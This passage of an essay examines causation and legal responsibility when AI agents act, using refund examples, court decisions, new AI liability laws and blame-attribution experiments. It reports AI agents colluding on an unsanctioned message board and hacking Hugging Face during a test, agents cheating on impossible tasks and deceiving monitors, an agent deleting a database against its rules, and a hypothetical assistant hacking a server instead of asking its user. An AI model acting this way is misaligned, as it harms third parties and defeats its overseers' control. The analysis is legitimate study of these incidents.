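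Preemption is harder to score because the result depends on which possibilities we allow. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy's throw a degree of 1 if we may hold Billy's miss fixed. But Billy is an accurate thrower, and a world where he throws at an intact bottle and misses may seem too odd to consider. If we rule it out, we have to make one change, supposing that he doesn't throw, and Suzy's degree falls to 1/2. The agent in the standby case has the same two possible scores. It gets 1 if we may suppose that the colleague is at her desk and ignores an unpaid refund, and 1/2 if we have to suppose that she was off sick. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. This gives the measure some support but doesn't show which of the two scores is right.

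### What courts accept

American tort law has long settled the case of the two fires. The leading decision is *Anderson* (Minnesota, 1920), in which a fire from a railway engine merged with another fire. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2022), it stands for the rule that a wrongdoer can be liable even if their act was only one of several sufficient causes. The American Law Institute adopted the rule in section 27 of the Restatement (Third). As Open Casebook reproduces it, the section treats each of several acts as a factual cause of the harm if each alone would have been a factual cause at the same time. Sebok (2024) reads the section as following *Anderson* even when the other cause was innocent. The section leaves open who pays how much, but Sebok, in *Damages*, explains that a later Restatement addresses this and makes two wrongdoers each liable for all or part of the damages.

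The wording fits the double call, where each sub-agent's call would have been enough, but not the standby, where there were not several acts because the colleague never made a payment.

In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court required the but-for test in a criminal case. Joshua Banka died after a binge on heroin, oxycodone and other drugs. He had bought the heroin from Marcus Burrage. A federal statute sets a minimum sentence of 20 years when death "results from" the use of the drug sold. Neither medical expert could say whether Banka would have lived without the heroin, though one thought his death would have been "very less likely". The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and the jury convicted Burrage.

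The Supreme Court reversed that conviction. Justice Scalia reasoned that a baseball team's 1–0 win results from its one home run, but nobody would say that a 5–2 win results from an early home run. He also asked how large a contribution would have to be to count, and whether it would be enough for a drug to make death 50 percent more likely, or 15 percent, or five. The government had no answer, and the Court thought such uncertainty unacceptable in criminal law.

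*Burrage* and section 27 conflict less than they seem to. The U.S. Supreme Court expressly left open what should happen when two causes are each enough, as when one attacker stabs a victim at the moment another shoots him. It didn't need to decide because no expert had said that the heroin alone would have killed Banka. It rejected liability for a contribution that was neither shown to be necessary nor enough by itself. One vote in a 5–0 decision is a contribution of this kind. Read literally, section 27 doesn't cover that vote either, since it alone would not have approved the refund. However, the Institute's comments extend the rule to groups of acts that are sufficient together.

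English law has gone further, at least for insurance. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court considered businesses' claims for losses in the Covid-19 pandemic. Fenchurch Law quotes the court's view that an insured event can be a cause even when it is "neither necessary nor sufficient to bring about the loss by itself", if it combines with many similar events to make the loss sufficiently inevitable. A vote in a 5–0 decision would meet that description. But the court was interpreting insurance policies, and a judge may be more willing to find causation when the result is an insurance payment than when it is 20 years in prison.

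Garmisa (2021) reports that Massachusetts's highest court has dropped the "substantial" factor test and returned to the stricter but-for test in most civil cases too, even where the parties allege several causes.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

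Most of the 700 agents were almost certainly not individually necessary for the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours beforehand, over 90 percent quickly joined in, and one coordinating agent remarked on "too many duplicate efforts". If, for illustration, any 50 agents would have been enough, 650 others would have to drop out before one agent became decisive, and its degree of responsibility would be 1/651. The real minimum is unknown, and the agents were not interchangeable.

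A few agents did things that the rest depended on. One set up the main message board, but another board had already existed for about five hours, so the agents might have gathered there instead. One found the first opening into Hugging Face, a second confirmed that it worked, and hundreds then turned to the attack. These agents resemble Suzy because their contributions were the ones that took effect. The Halpern-Pearl definition and counterfactual NESS can count them as causes even if others would soon have found the same opening. The but-for test depends on whether others would have found it, which we can't determine from the records of what the agents did.

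The evidence on coordinators is mixed. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one coordinator sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. But its share fell from about 20 percent to about 5 percent by the day of the attack, when other coordinators were busier. This decline suggests the attack could have gone on without it.

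The nearest thing to an experiment came early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, including those of every central coordinator of the attack that the investigators had identified. Activity against Hugging Face dropped significantly. The investigators attribute the drop partly to the runs ending and partly to the attack's failure to find what the agents were looking for. Because so many agents stopped together, the drop is evidence about the group but only weak evidence about any single agent.

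Conditions that affected all the agents at once are more likely to pass the but-for test. OpenAI had unintentionally given some agents impossible tasks, and those agents were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat. The agents also shared a software store through which they could notice one another. Changing either condition might have prevented the attack, whereas removing one agent probably would not have. So under the but-for test, OpenAI's choices may count as causes while those of nearly every agent do not. A test for delegated autonomy should find the reverse, because the agents joined an attack that they recognised as outside their assigned tasks.

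An agent in such a crowd could also excuse itself by reasoning that the attack would happen with or without it. But Beckers holds an agent responsible for an outcome it caused if it believed it could have made the outcome less likely, or could have made itself less likely to be a cause without making the outcome more likely. The second condition can apply to an agent that expected the attack to go ahead anyway, because it could have stood aside. Responsibility in this sense is weaker than blame, and Beckers's definition assumes that the agent had control.

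### Who chooses the variables

Critics have long objected that these verdicts depend on which variables the modeller includes. Halpern agrees but considers this a strength. For example, when a drunk 18-year-old dies on a sharp bend, a road engineer and a politician can each build a model that suits their purpose, then argue openly about which is better.

Sometimes the choice is easy to defend. Suppose the payment tool in the double call instead paid the first call to arrive and rejected the other as a duplicate. A model with only A1, A2 and R would represent this case and the batch identically. In a model that also has variables for which call the tool accepted, the first call is the sole cause, just as Suzy's rock, and not Billy's, broke the bottle. The tool's log would show which call it accepted.

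Other additions are more suspicious. Halpern describes a forest fire in which lightning and a dropped match were each enough. He adds a variable for a match without lightning, and rewrites the equation so that the forest burns if there is lightning or a match without lightning. The forest burns in exactly the same circumstances as before, but the lightning is now the only cause, and the match is not even part of one. The company behind the second sub-agent could do the same with the double call, by writing that the refund goes out if the first sub-agent calls or if the second calls alone. Its equations would predict every payment correctly, and its own agent would no longer be a cause. Halpern defends the extra variable on the grounds that it shows what the modeller cares about, in this case whether the lightning was responsible, but two companies in a dispute will not agree on what to care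 about.

Which values each variable can take also matters. In another of Wright's examples, one polluter discharges 15 units of waste and a second discharges 13, when 14 are enough to do harm. Under the 2005 definition, as Halpern explains, the second polluter is a cause if the first could have discharged, say, 4 units, but not if the first could only discharge all 15 or nothing. He suggests looking at whether the first polluter could really vary the amount or only choose between all and nothing. This makes no difference under the 2015 definition, which doesn't involve hypothetical discharges such as 4 units. But under that definition the second polluter is not a cause at all, and Halpern notes that the law would typically treat it as a contributing cause.

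Part of this is easier to settle for AI agents, because a tool's definition lists the values a call can take. Anyone can check whether the shop's agent could have paid half a refund. But the analyst still has to choose how finely to divide the system. If the five voters are copies of one model, the analyst can give each copy its own variable or use one variable for the model they share. After a 5–0 vote, each copy has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, while the shared model has a degree of 1 if changing it would have switched all five votes.

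## How the law decides whose act it was

When several parties pass the but-for test, a court still has to decide which of them did the act. If a man throws a stone through a window, he broke it, and the stone was only his instrument. If he dares a friend to throw the stone, the window still wouldn't have broken without him, but most people would say the friend broke it. Lawyers need this distinction in many fields, and four of their tests are worth trying on the 900-euro refund.

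### Free and informed choices

The best-known test comes from Hart and Honoré's book *Causation in the Law* (1959). Suppose one person sets up a situation and a second person uses it to do harm. Hart and Honoré hold that if the second person's act was free, deliberate and informed, the first person did not cause the harm, even though it would not have happened without the first person. Lawyers call the second person's act an intervening act. An act done under threat or out of duty is not free in this sense, and an act done in ignorance of the facts is not informed.

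In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. Kennedy's act was clearly a but-for cause of the death, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. The House of Lords quashed the conviction because Bosque was an adult who knew what was in the syringe and chose to inject it.

In civil cases, someone else's deliberate act does not always break the causal link. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), young offenders on a work trip to an island escaped at night while the officers in charge were in bed. They took one yacht and damaged another. Nobody forced them, but the House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable because the officers were there to prevent such behaviour.

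In all three versions of the refund, no person makes a choice after the employee sends her message and before the payment is made, so there is no intervening act and the payment traces back to her. Replacing the agent with a human clerk could change this result. A clerk told to "refund order 114 in full" acts out of duty, so his act is not fully free. If she tells him to keep customers from leaving, he picks order 114 himself, and his choice looks more like an intervening act, although she invited it. The test can therefore begin to separate version 1 from version 3, but only if a person makes the choice.

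### Acting through an innocent agent

The Model Penal Code is a 1962 template for American criminal statutes. Under section 2.06, if a person has the state of mind that a crime requires and causes an "innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in the criminal conduct, the first person is accountable for that conduct.

In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the child's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and told her it was medicine. The nurse didn't think the baby needed any and left the bottle on a mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old son later found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges held the mother guilty of murder. She hadn't planned for the boy to give the drug, but she intended the death and he didn't understand what he was doing.

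To apply this to the refund, we have to change the example so that the refund is a crime. Suppose nothing was wrong with order 114, and the customer is the employee's brother.

In version 1, she is as guilty as if she had taken the money from a till. A prosecutor would not need section 2.06, which covers acts carried out through other people, because stealing with a machine is ordinary theft. In version 2, her guilt depends on whether she intended a refund. If she knew that the agent nearly always refunds complaints, the vaguer wording doesn't help her. In version 3, as I first told it, she had never heard of order 114, so she is not guilty of theft. But if she had checked beforehand that her brother was the only customer likely to leave, she would have been stealing by telling the agent to "keep customers from leaving".

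The agent picks the customer and the remedy in both forms of version 3, yet she is innocent in one and guilty in the other. The innocent-agency test separates the original three versions by what she knew and wanted, which needn't match what she left open in the message.

If software does something criminal that nobody wanted, there may be nobody to convict. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who knowingly access a computer without authorisation (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker that an agent's intentions would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". But Michael Zweiback, another former prosecutor, thought the department had statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. The FBI's director suggested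 the bureau would concentrate on people who build models in order to commit crimes, which would leave out a test that went wrong.

### The right to control the work

An employer usually has to pay for harm its employees negligently cause at work, while someone who hires an independent contractor usually does not have to pay for harm the contractor causes. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a worker is an employee if the principal "controls or has the right to control the manner and means" of the work.

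The U.S. Supreme Court applied an older form of this test in *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989). A group that campaigned for homeless people had commissioned James Earl Reid to make a sculpture of a homeless family on a steam grate. The group chose the subject and settled details such as a shopping cart for the family's belongings. When both sides claimed the copyright, the Court had to decide whether Reid had been an employee. It found he was an independent contractor. He had worked in his own studio with his own tools and little daily supervision, and the Court did not treat the group's control over the sculpture's details as decisive.

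The right to control exists whether or not anyone uses it. In versions 1, 2 and 3, the shop can equally well rewrite its agent's instructions, remove the refund function, or stop the agent halfway through a job, so its right to control is the same in all three. This also applies to human workers. A hospital can employ a surgeon without ever telling her where to cut.

The hypothetical question in this test is about authority, namely whether the worker would be bound to obey if the principal gave an order about how to do the work. An engineer who ignores such an order breaches a duty, but an AI agent has no duties, so the shop's right to give it orders provides control only to the extent that the agent usually follows them. The PocketOS agent, for example, broke the written safety rules it had been given.

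The second part of Section 7.07 fits agents better. An employer is liable only for acts within the scope of employment, which excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The PocketOS agent deleted the database while trying to complete a routine task. If a human employee had made the same mistake and damaged a customer's business, the employer would probably have been liable, even though it never wanted the deletion. The criminal law doctrine of innocent agency wouldn't apply, because nobody had a guilty intention.

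Whether courts will treat AI agents this way is unsettled. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) considers it plausible that they could extend employers' liability to AI agents acting for designers or users. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejects the idea for English law. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce reasons that one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI is not a legal person. The taskforce does accept that some defendants could be liable on other grounds. Hospitals, for example, owe their patients a duty that they cannot pass on, so a hospital would probably be liable for harm its AI did to a patient, even if it had not been careless in using the AI.

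### Who makes the copy

Courts in copyright cases have had to decide who acts when a machine does something on request. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the cable company Cablevision planned a video recorder that kept its recordings on the company's computers. A customer would pick a programme with a remote control, and Cablevision's system would record a copy for that customer. Television networks and film studios sued, arguing that Cablevision was making the copies. A federal appeals court held that the customer made them.

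The court compared Cablevision to a shop that lets customers use its photocopier. It distinguished asking a human employee to make a copy from giving a command to a system that "automatically obeys commands and engages in no volitional conduct". The networks and studios had not argued that Cablevision was liable for helping its customers infringe, so the court did not rule on that.

Justice Scalia developed the test in his dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014). He reasoned that at a copy shop, the customer chooses what to copy and runs the machine. A video-on-demand service also responds automatically to its customers, but the company chooses which films to offer, and Scalia thought this choice was enough to make the company the performer. The majority ruled against Aereo because it resembled the cable companies Congress had meant to cover, so the case didn't settle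 how the test works.

This test separates the versions most clearly. In version 1, the employee chose the payment and the agent obeyed, so she made the payment, much as Cablevision's customer made the copy. In version 2, she asked the agent to resolve a complaint, and a refund was only one way to do that. In version 3, she gave no command for this payment.

These tests don't settle who made the payment in version 3. The appeals court had two categories, a human employee who decides to operate the copier and a system that automatically obeys. The shop's agent fits neither, because it isn't human and it picked order 114 without a command to do so. Scalia's test attributes the act to whoever chose the content. The people at a video service choose its films, but nobody at the shop or at the company that trained the model chose order 114, so the test, taken literally, leaves the payment without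 a human author. A judge would probably avoid that result by holding that the shop acts through whatever system it runs. That would be sensible, but the ruling would no longer depend on who chose the payment.

### The four tests compared

| Test | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | What the result turns on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervening act | Employee | Employee | Employee | Whether another person made a free and informed choice |
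| Innocent agency, if the refund is a theft | Guilty | Guilty if she intended a refund | Not guilty, unless she intended this payment | Her knowledge and intention |
| Right to control | The shop | The shop | The shop | Authority over how the work is done |
| Volitional conduct | Employee | Unclear | No person | Who chose this payment |

Only the second and fourth rows distinguish version 1 from version 3. Neither the intervening-act test nor the right-to-control test is counterfactual in the way the but-for test is. In *Kennedy*, Bosque's death depended completely on Kennedy's syringe, yet Kennedy did not cause it in law, which shows how little counterfactual dependence can matter once a court considers choice. Innocent agency does include a causal step, since the defendant must cause the other person to act, but the verdicts on the employee differ because her state of mind differs.

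The volitional conduct requirement comes closest to a counterfactual test. If Cablevision's customer had picked another programme, the system would have copied that one instead. This is the same small-edit contrast as in version 1, where changing "114" to "115" sent the money to someone else. Some judges also treat the requirement as a test of causation. In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), another federal appeals court held that "volition" here stands for the ordinary requirement that the defendant be the proximate cause of the infringement, rather than for an act of will.

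### California's ban on the autonomy defence

Lawmakers have started to decide which of these arguments a company may use about an AI. The clearest rule is California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI alleged to have harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

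*Artificial intelligence* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, found one defendant, Air Canada, that had tried such a defence, and none that had won with it. In 2022, the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02.

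Two business groups opposed the bill because they feared that courts would read it as banning any evidence about an AI's behaviour, even evidence relevant to causation. The California Legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify the point. Under the final text, a defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability, and may show that someone else was at fault. Plaintiffs must prove everything they had to prove before.

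California's AB 316 stops a company from presenting its AI as an intervening actor, but does not change the but-for test. If a customer of PocketOS sued the maker of Cursor in California, the maker could not defend itself by arguing that the agent deleted the database on its own. It could still argue that the outage would have happened anyway, that nobody could have foreseen such a deletion, or that PocketOS should not have left a powerful token in a file.

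The distinction is harder to maintain in court than on paper. A defendant may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, and this is most of what a company would have wanted to argue under the defence that AB 316 forbids. Judges will have to decide how far a defendant can describe an agent's independence to show that its conduct was unforeseeable. If they give defendants wide latitude, AB 316 will affect how the defence is worded more than how likely it is to succeed.

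### Singapore and the disobedient assistant

Singapore has no equivalent statute. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), published by the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), sets out discussions among a working group of more than 20 lawyers on how existing law would apply. The group thought that when an agent follows its instructions, courts can "look through" it to the person who gave them, but that human intention behind the act becomes hard to find when the agent departs from the instructions or carries them out in an unexpected way.

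The nearest Singapore precedent concerns simpler software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading firm's program to sell Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange argued that the trades were not binding because the firm knew they were a mistake. Computers had made the trades without human involvement, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked at what the firm's programmer knew when writing the program, found no knowledge of the mistake, and upheld the trades. One judge would have asked instead what a reasonable trader would have thought of the trades.

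The majority's approach works when the programmer has fixed in advance what the program will do. It would also work reasonably well for version 1, with the employee in the programmer's place. In version 3, a court that looks past the agent to the person behind it finds someone who wanted to keep customers and had no view about order 114.

The working group tested the law on a made-up case. Alice has an AI assistant and tells it to ask her before it takes any high-impact action. She asks it to book a place in a popular class that opens at midnight. The document with her details is on a cloud provider's server, which is down for maintenance, so the assistant hacks into the server. The hack causes the provider further losses and exposes other people's data. The assistant's written reasoning shows that it recognised the hack as a high-impact action and would have consulted Alice, but she was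 asleep and the class might fill up.

Alice's request passes the but-for test, since the hack would not have happened without it. If the provider accused her of giving careless instructions, she could answer that the agent had set aside an instruction to ask first, so a better one might have made no difference. In that case her carelessness, if there was any, would not be a cause. This argument relies on the agent's written reasoning, which IMDA warns is not always faithful. The PocketOS agent's confession had the same weakness.

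Much of the group's disagreement was about foreseeability. In negligence, a defendant need only foresee the type of harm, and usually not how it comes about. A company that deploys a trading agent can foresee financial losses even if it never imagined that the agent would steal from other users' accounts. Some members argued that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so the companies and users involved have in effect foreseen the harm. That seems too strong to me, because expecting surprises in general is not the same as foreseeing a particular type of harm, and IMDA notes the same difficulty in Alice's case. The group also accepted that the hack could have happened even if every party took reasonable care.

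### The English view of misuse and autonomy

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce treats a person's misuse of an AI very differently from the AI's own unexpected conduct. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes the taskforce's comparison to a knife maker, who presumably knows that criminals sometimes use knives but is not generally liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation. A developer or deployer is similarly unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses its AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company failed to prevent misuse that it could and should have prevented.

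The starting point is reversed for autonomous acts, where the taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that the developer or deployer would be liable, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that much will depend on the AI's capabilities, its level of autonomy, and how closely people supervised it or should have supervised it.

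So an AI's choice is less likely to break the chain of causation than a criminal's, even though Freshfields describes autonomous acts as closer in substance to human decisions. The taskforce treats AI agents rather like the young offenders in *Dorset Yacht*, who acted for themselves but whose supervisors could still be liable for what they did. One practical reason is that a victim can sue a criminal whose act breaks the chain, whereas an AI has no money and cannot be sued.

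If the act was unforeseeable and nobody was at fault, the victim may get nothing. The taskforce expects strict liability for defective products to matter mainly when the AI is part of a physical product. In other cases where nobody is at fault, it considers that "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

### The FTC and the suit against OpenAI

American regulators have taken a similar line on agents that go wrong. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, reports that Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson places accountability on the human operators rather than on the tools. His view carries weight in consumer protection law, which the FTC enforces. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, thinks that consumer protection liability extends to what autonomous agents do, but that criminal hacking laws may not.

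Two years earlier, Ferguson had sided with a developer, Rytr, which the FTC had penalised for offering an AI writing tool capable of producing fake consumer reviews. As Zweifel-Keegan recounts, Ferguson objected that the agency was stretching its powers by punishing a company because other people could use its general-purpose tool to deceive. Hart and Honoré would find this easy to reconcile with his later position. Somebody who asks Rytr for a fake review makes a free and informed choice that comes between the developer's act and the harm, whereas no person makes such a choice when an agent breaks into a server during a test.

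The courts may soon have to consider these questions. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that this makes it a public nuisance under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

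According to the complaint, OpenAI's models "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. A company might offer the same description in an autonomy defence, but Bonta uses it against OpenAI, because a company that knows its models disobey can expect them to do so again. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", and *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bonta called it one of "80 known incidents".

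OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This may help to show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it also suggests that the problem was foreseeable. Much will depend on what OpenAI knew before July, since incidents that came to light later are weak evidence of what it should have expected.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of building and testing the models without enough protection, so the state does not have to show that OpenAI controlled what the agents did. This makes the suit much easier to bring than one in which the state had to prove that the attack was OpenAI's act, but a win for California would not establish that it was. It is also unclear how much AB 316 adds, because it covers harm "to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff here is the state, while the agents hacked Hugging Face.

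### Is an agent only an instrument?

There are good reasons to treat an AI agent as an instrument, even when it makes its own decisions. It cannot pay damages, and if its autonomy were a defence, companies could reduce their liability by supervising their products less, which would defeat the purpose of liability. Words such as "rogue" may also distract from what people did. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that responsibility should follow the people who wrote the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. In the PocketOS case, people had decided where to keep the token, what it could do, and whether deletions took effect immediately.

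But the instrument view can put the loss on the wrong person. The supplier's terms of use hold Alice responsible for everything her assistant does. If the assistant is merely her instrument, then the hack was her act and the terms look fair. Yet she had asked for a place in a class and told the assistant to check with her before doing anything serious. The supplier designed the assistant and could have tested whether it obeyed such instructions, so it had far more opportunity to prevent the hack than she did.

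Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 changed who is liable when a person hands over control of a car. According to the think tank interface, the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself in self-driving mode, and the manufacturer or software developer is responsible instead. If the same person takes the wheel, ordinary driving law applies again. This works because a car has a defined self-driving mode, so it is fairly easy to tell who was driving. The shop's agent has no separate mode of this kind, and the employee moves from version 1 to version 3 by typing a different sentence.

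Deciding whose act it was becomes even harder when agents delegate to other agents. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), describes a person who gives a task to an agent that spreads the work across thousands of subagents. He says that by the end, no human can easily reconstruct who decided what.

Weinstock and two colleagues look to medieval animal law for a middle course. They sort AI systems by how risky they are and whether a person or organisation can answer for them. A low-risk chatbot with a clear owner is like a Pomeranian, a system that helps prioritise emergency patients is more like a pit bull, and dangerous systems that nobody controls are like wolves. The comparison is useful because the law has never needed to pretend that an animal has no will of its own, and it can hold a dog's owner liable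 for a bite without claiming that the owner did the biting.

On this approach, a court could hold the shop liable for the refund in version 3 and still find that the agent chose it. The finding would matter when several parties have to share a loss. AB 316 allows evidence of comparative fault, and the Singapore group suggested that each party's level of control could help divide liability between developers, providers and deployers. To divide it this way, a court would need to know how much of the action each party had settled, and none of the four tests includes a way to measure that.

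## How people divide causation between a user and an AI

In American courts, jurors often divide a loss between several parties. They have no formal measure of how much of an action each party determined, so they rely on ordinary judgment. Judges do too when they choose among causes, and Hart and Honoré based their account of legal causation on common sense. If people's ordinary judgments separate tool use from delegated autonomy, those judgments may reflect something that the but-for test misses, but they may also reflect things that have little to do with control.

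### One bank hack, three requests

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* describes five online experiments in which Carro and Lagnado tested this with people in the UK and the US. Participants read a short story in which a user called Henry Brown talks to an AI system, which later hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank and causes millions of dollars in losses.

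In the first experiment's scenario, Brown asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack the bank. The 50 participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses. The AI averaged 80 and Brown 42. Participants also blamed the AI more, by 78 to 45.

The second experiment compared three stories:

- **Dictated hack.** Brown tells the AI to "generate money quickly by infiltrating accounts at Zonda National Bank", and it does so.
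- **Vague request.** Brown asks only for money, and the AI chooses the hack.
- **No request.** Brown mentions that he wants money for a political campaign. The AI infers that money would increase its own influence and hacks the bank for that purpose.

The dictated hack resembles "refund order 114 in full", and the vague request resembles "keep customers from leaving". The refund example has no counterpart to the third story, because the employee always gives some instruction.

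Participants also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution. In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado similarly asked how likely it was that the outcome "would have still happened" if it weren't for the agent. This is the but-for test on a scale from 0, meaning the harm could not have happened without that party, to 100, meaning it would have happened anyway. A low score therefore means the harm depended strongly on that party.

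| Average rating | Dictated hack | Vague request | No request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown as a cause | 82 | 51 | 48 |
| AI as a cause | 62 | 80 | 78 |
| Blame for Brown | 87 | 50 | 49 |
| Blame for the AI | 47 | 74 | 73 |
| Losses still likely without Brown | 23 | 41 | 48 |
| Losses still likely without the AI | 21 | 19 | 29 |

Each participant read one story, so each column comes from a different group of just over 50 people. The paper has small inconsistencies, but none of them changes the pattern. For example, it lists 159 people recruited but 162 analysed, and some averages differ slightly between the text and the appendix.

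### Equal dependence, unequal causation

When Brown dictated the hack, participants rated him well above the AI as a cause, 82 to 62. Yet they thought the losses depended about equally on both, with scores of 23 and 21. If people's causal ratings followed only the but-for test, Brown and the AI should have received about the same rating.

The AI's causal rating rose from 62 to 80 when it chose the hack itself, while its dependence score barely changed, from 21 to 19. Carro and Lagnado suggest that autonomy explains the difference. People may see an AI that carries out an explicit order as under the user's control, and so attribute the harm to the user.

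That would help people tell a tool from a delegate, but there are two reasons for caution. Carro and Lagnado didn't ask participants how much control each party had, so they infer control from the causal ratings. Brown's dependence score also changed between stories, from 23 for the dictated hack to 41 for the vague request, so weaker dependence could account for some of the fall in his causal rating.

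The average of 41 is odd in itself, because nothing happens in that story until Brown types his request, so a causal model of it would give 0. Some participants may have assumed that another user would soon have typed something similar. Participants also disagreed a great deal, with a standard deviation of 35 points.

Participants gave Brown nearly the same causal rating when he made a vague request for money (51) as when he made no request and only talked about his plans (48). If the ratings depended on how much he had decided, they should have dropped further when he didn't even set the goal.

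### The AI gives the orders

The third experiment, with 160 new participants, swapped the roles. When the AI told Brown to hack the bank and he did it, participants again rated Brown as more of a cause than the AI, by 84 to 56. The dependence scores were again close, at 29 for Brown and 31 for the AI. So when the order to commit the crime was explicit, people treated the human as the main cause whether he gave it or carried it out.

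When the AI told Brown only to "generate money quickly" and he thought of the hack, he was rated 93 and the AI 27. When Brown gave the instruction and the AI thought of the hack, the AI was rated 80 and Brown 51. Whoever thought of the hack got the higher rating both times, but Brown was rated higher than the AI in the same role.

Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see humans as freer to depart from instructions. If so, the extra points reflect a belief about control, which is reasonable in many cases. But people may simply judge humans by a stricter standard, and the ratings can't distinguish between the two explanations.

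### A developer, and an AI in two parts

The fourth experiment added the AI's developer. In the dictated hack, the developer had learned from security tests that the system could suggest attacks on banks, and released it anyway. In the vague request, the developer had not tested the system properly. The fifth experiment instead split the AI into a language model, which planned the hack, and an "agentic tool", which carried it out. Each experiment recruited 160 people.

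| Party | Cause, dictated hack | Losses still likely without it | Cause, vague request | Losses still likely without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *With a developer* | | | | |
| Brown | 86 | 59 | 38 | 57 |
| AI | 54 | 24 | 73 | 19 |
| Developer | 78 | 29 | 82 | 28 |
| *With the AI split in two* | | | | |
| Brown | 89 | 20 | 25 | 31 |
| Language model | 52 | 21 | 69 | 24 |
| Agentic tool | 57 | 19 | 78 | 21 |

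Across the five experiments, judgments of causation and dependence differed most in the version of the dictated hack that included a developer. Participants rated Brown the most causal party, at 86, but thought the losses depended on him least. They may have reasoned that once such a dangerous system was on the market, some other criminal would have used it if Brown hadn't. Brown would then be like the agent in the standby refund, which caused a payment that a colleague would otherwise have made.

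Splitting the AI had the most effect on the vague request, where Brown's causal rating fell from 51 in the second experiment to 25, even though he typed the same words and the outcome was the same. This is a problem for using such ratings to measure control. Nearly every AI agent consists of a model and some tools, so a user's lawyer could lower the user's apparent share just by describing the system in more detail.

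Part of that drop may come from other differences between the experiments. In the second experiment, the story ended with Brown explaining in court that he had wanted the money for a political campaign. The fourth and fifth experiments left this out, as did the first, in which Brown scored 42. Compared with the first experiment, splitting the AI still lowers his rating by 17 points, but adding the developer lowers it by only 4, which could easily be chance. Carro and Lagnado report a significant fall from adding the developer because they compare it with the second experiment. The developer story also had Brown go grocery shopping and leave the AI unsupervised, which may have raised his rating and hidden some of the effect. Participants in the fourth and fifth experiments were also about eight years older on average than those in the second.

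### Control or guilt?

In the dictated hack, Brown is a "malicious user" who orders a crime and chooses the means, whereas in the vague request he leaves the means open and asks for nothing illegal. His higher causal rating in the dictated hack could therefore reflect his control, his guilt, or both.

How blameworthy someone seems can, by itself, shift people's causal judgments. In one experiment in *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992), a speeding driver had an accident. Participants named him as the primary cause more often when he was speeding to hide a vial of cocaine than to hide his parents' anniversary present, although what he was hiding did not affect how well he could steer.

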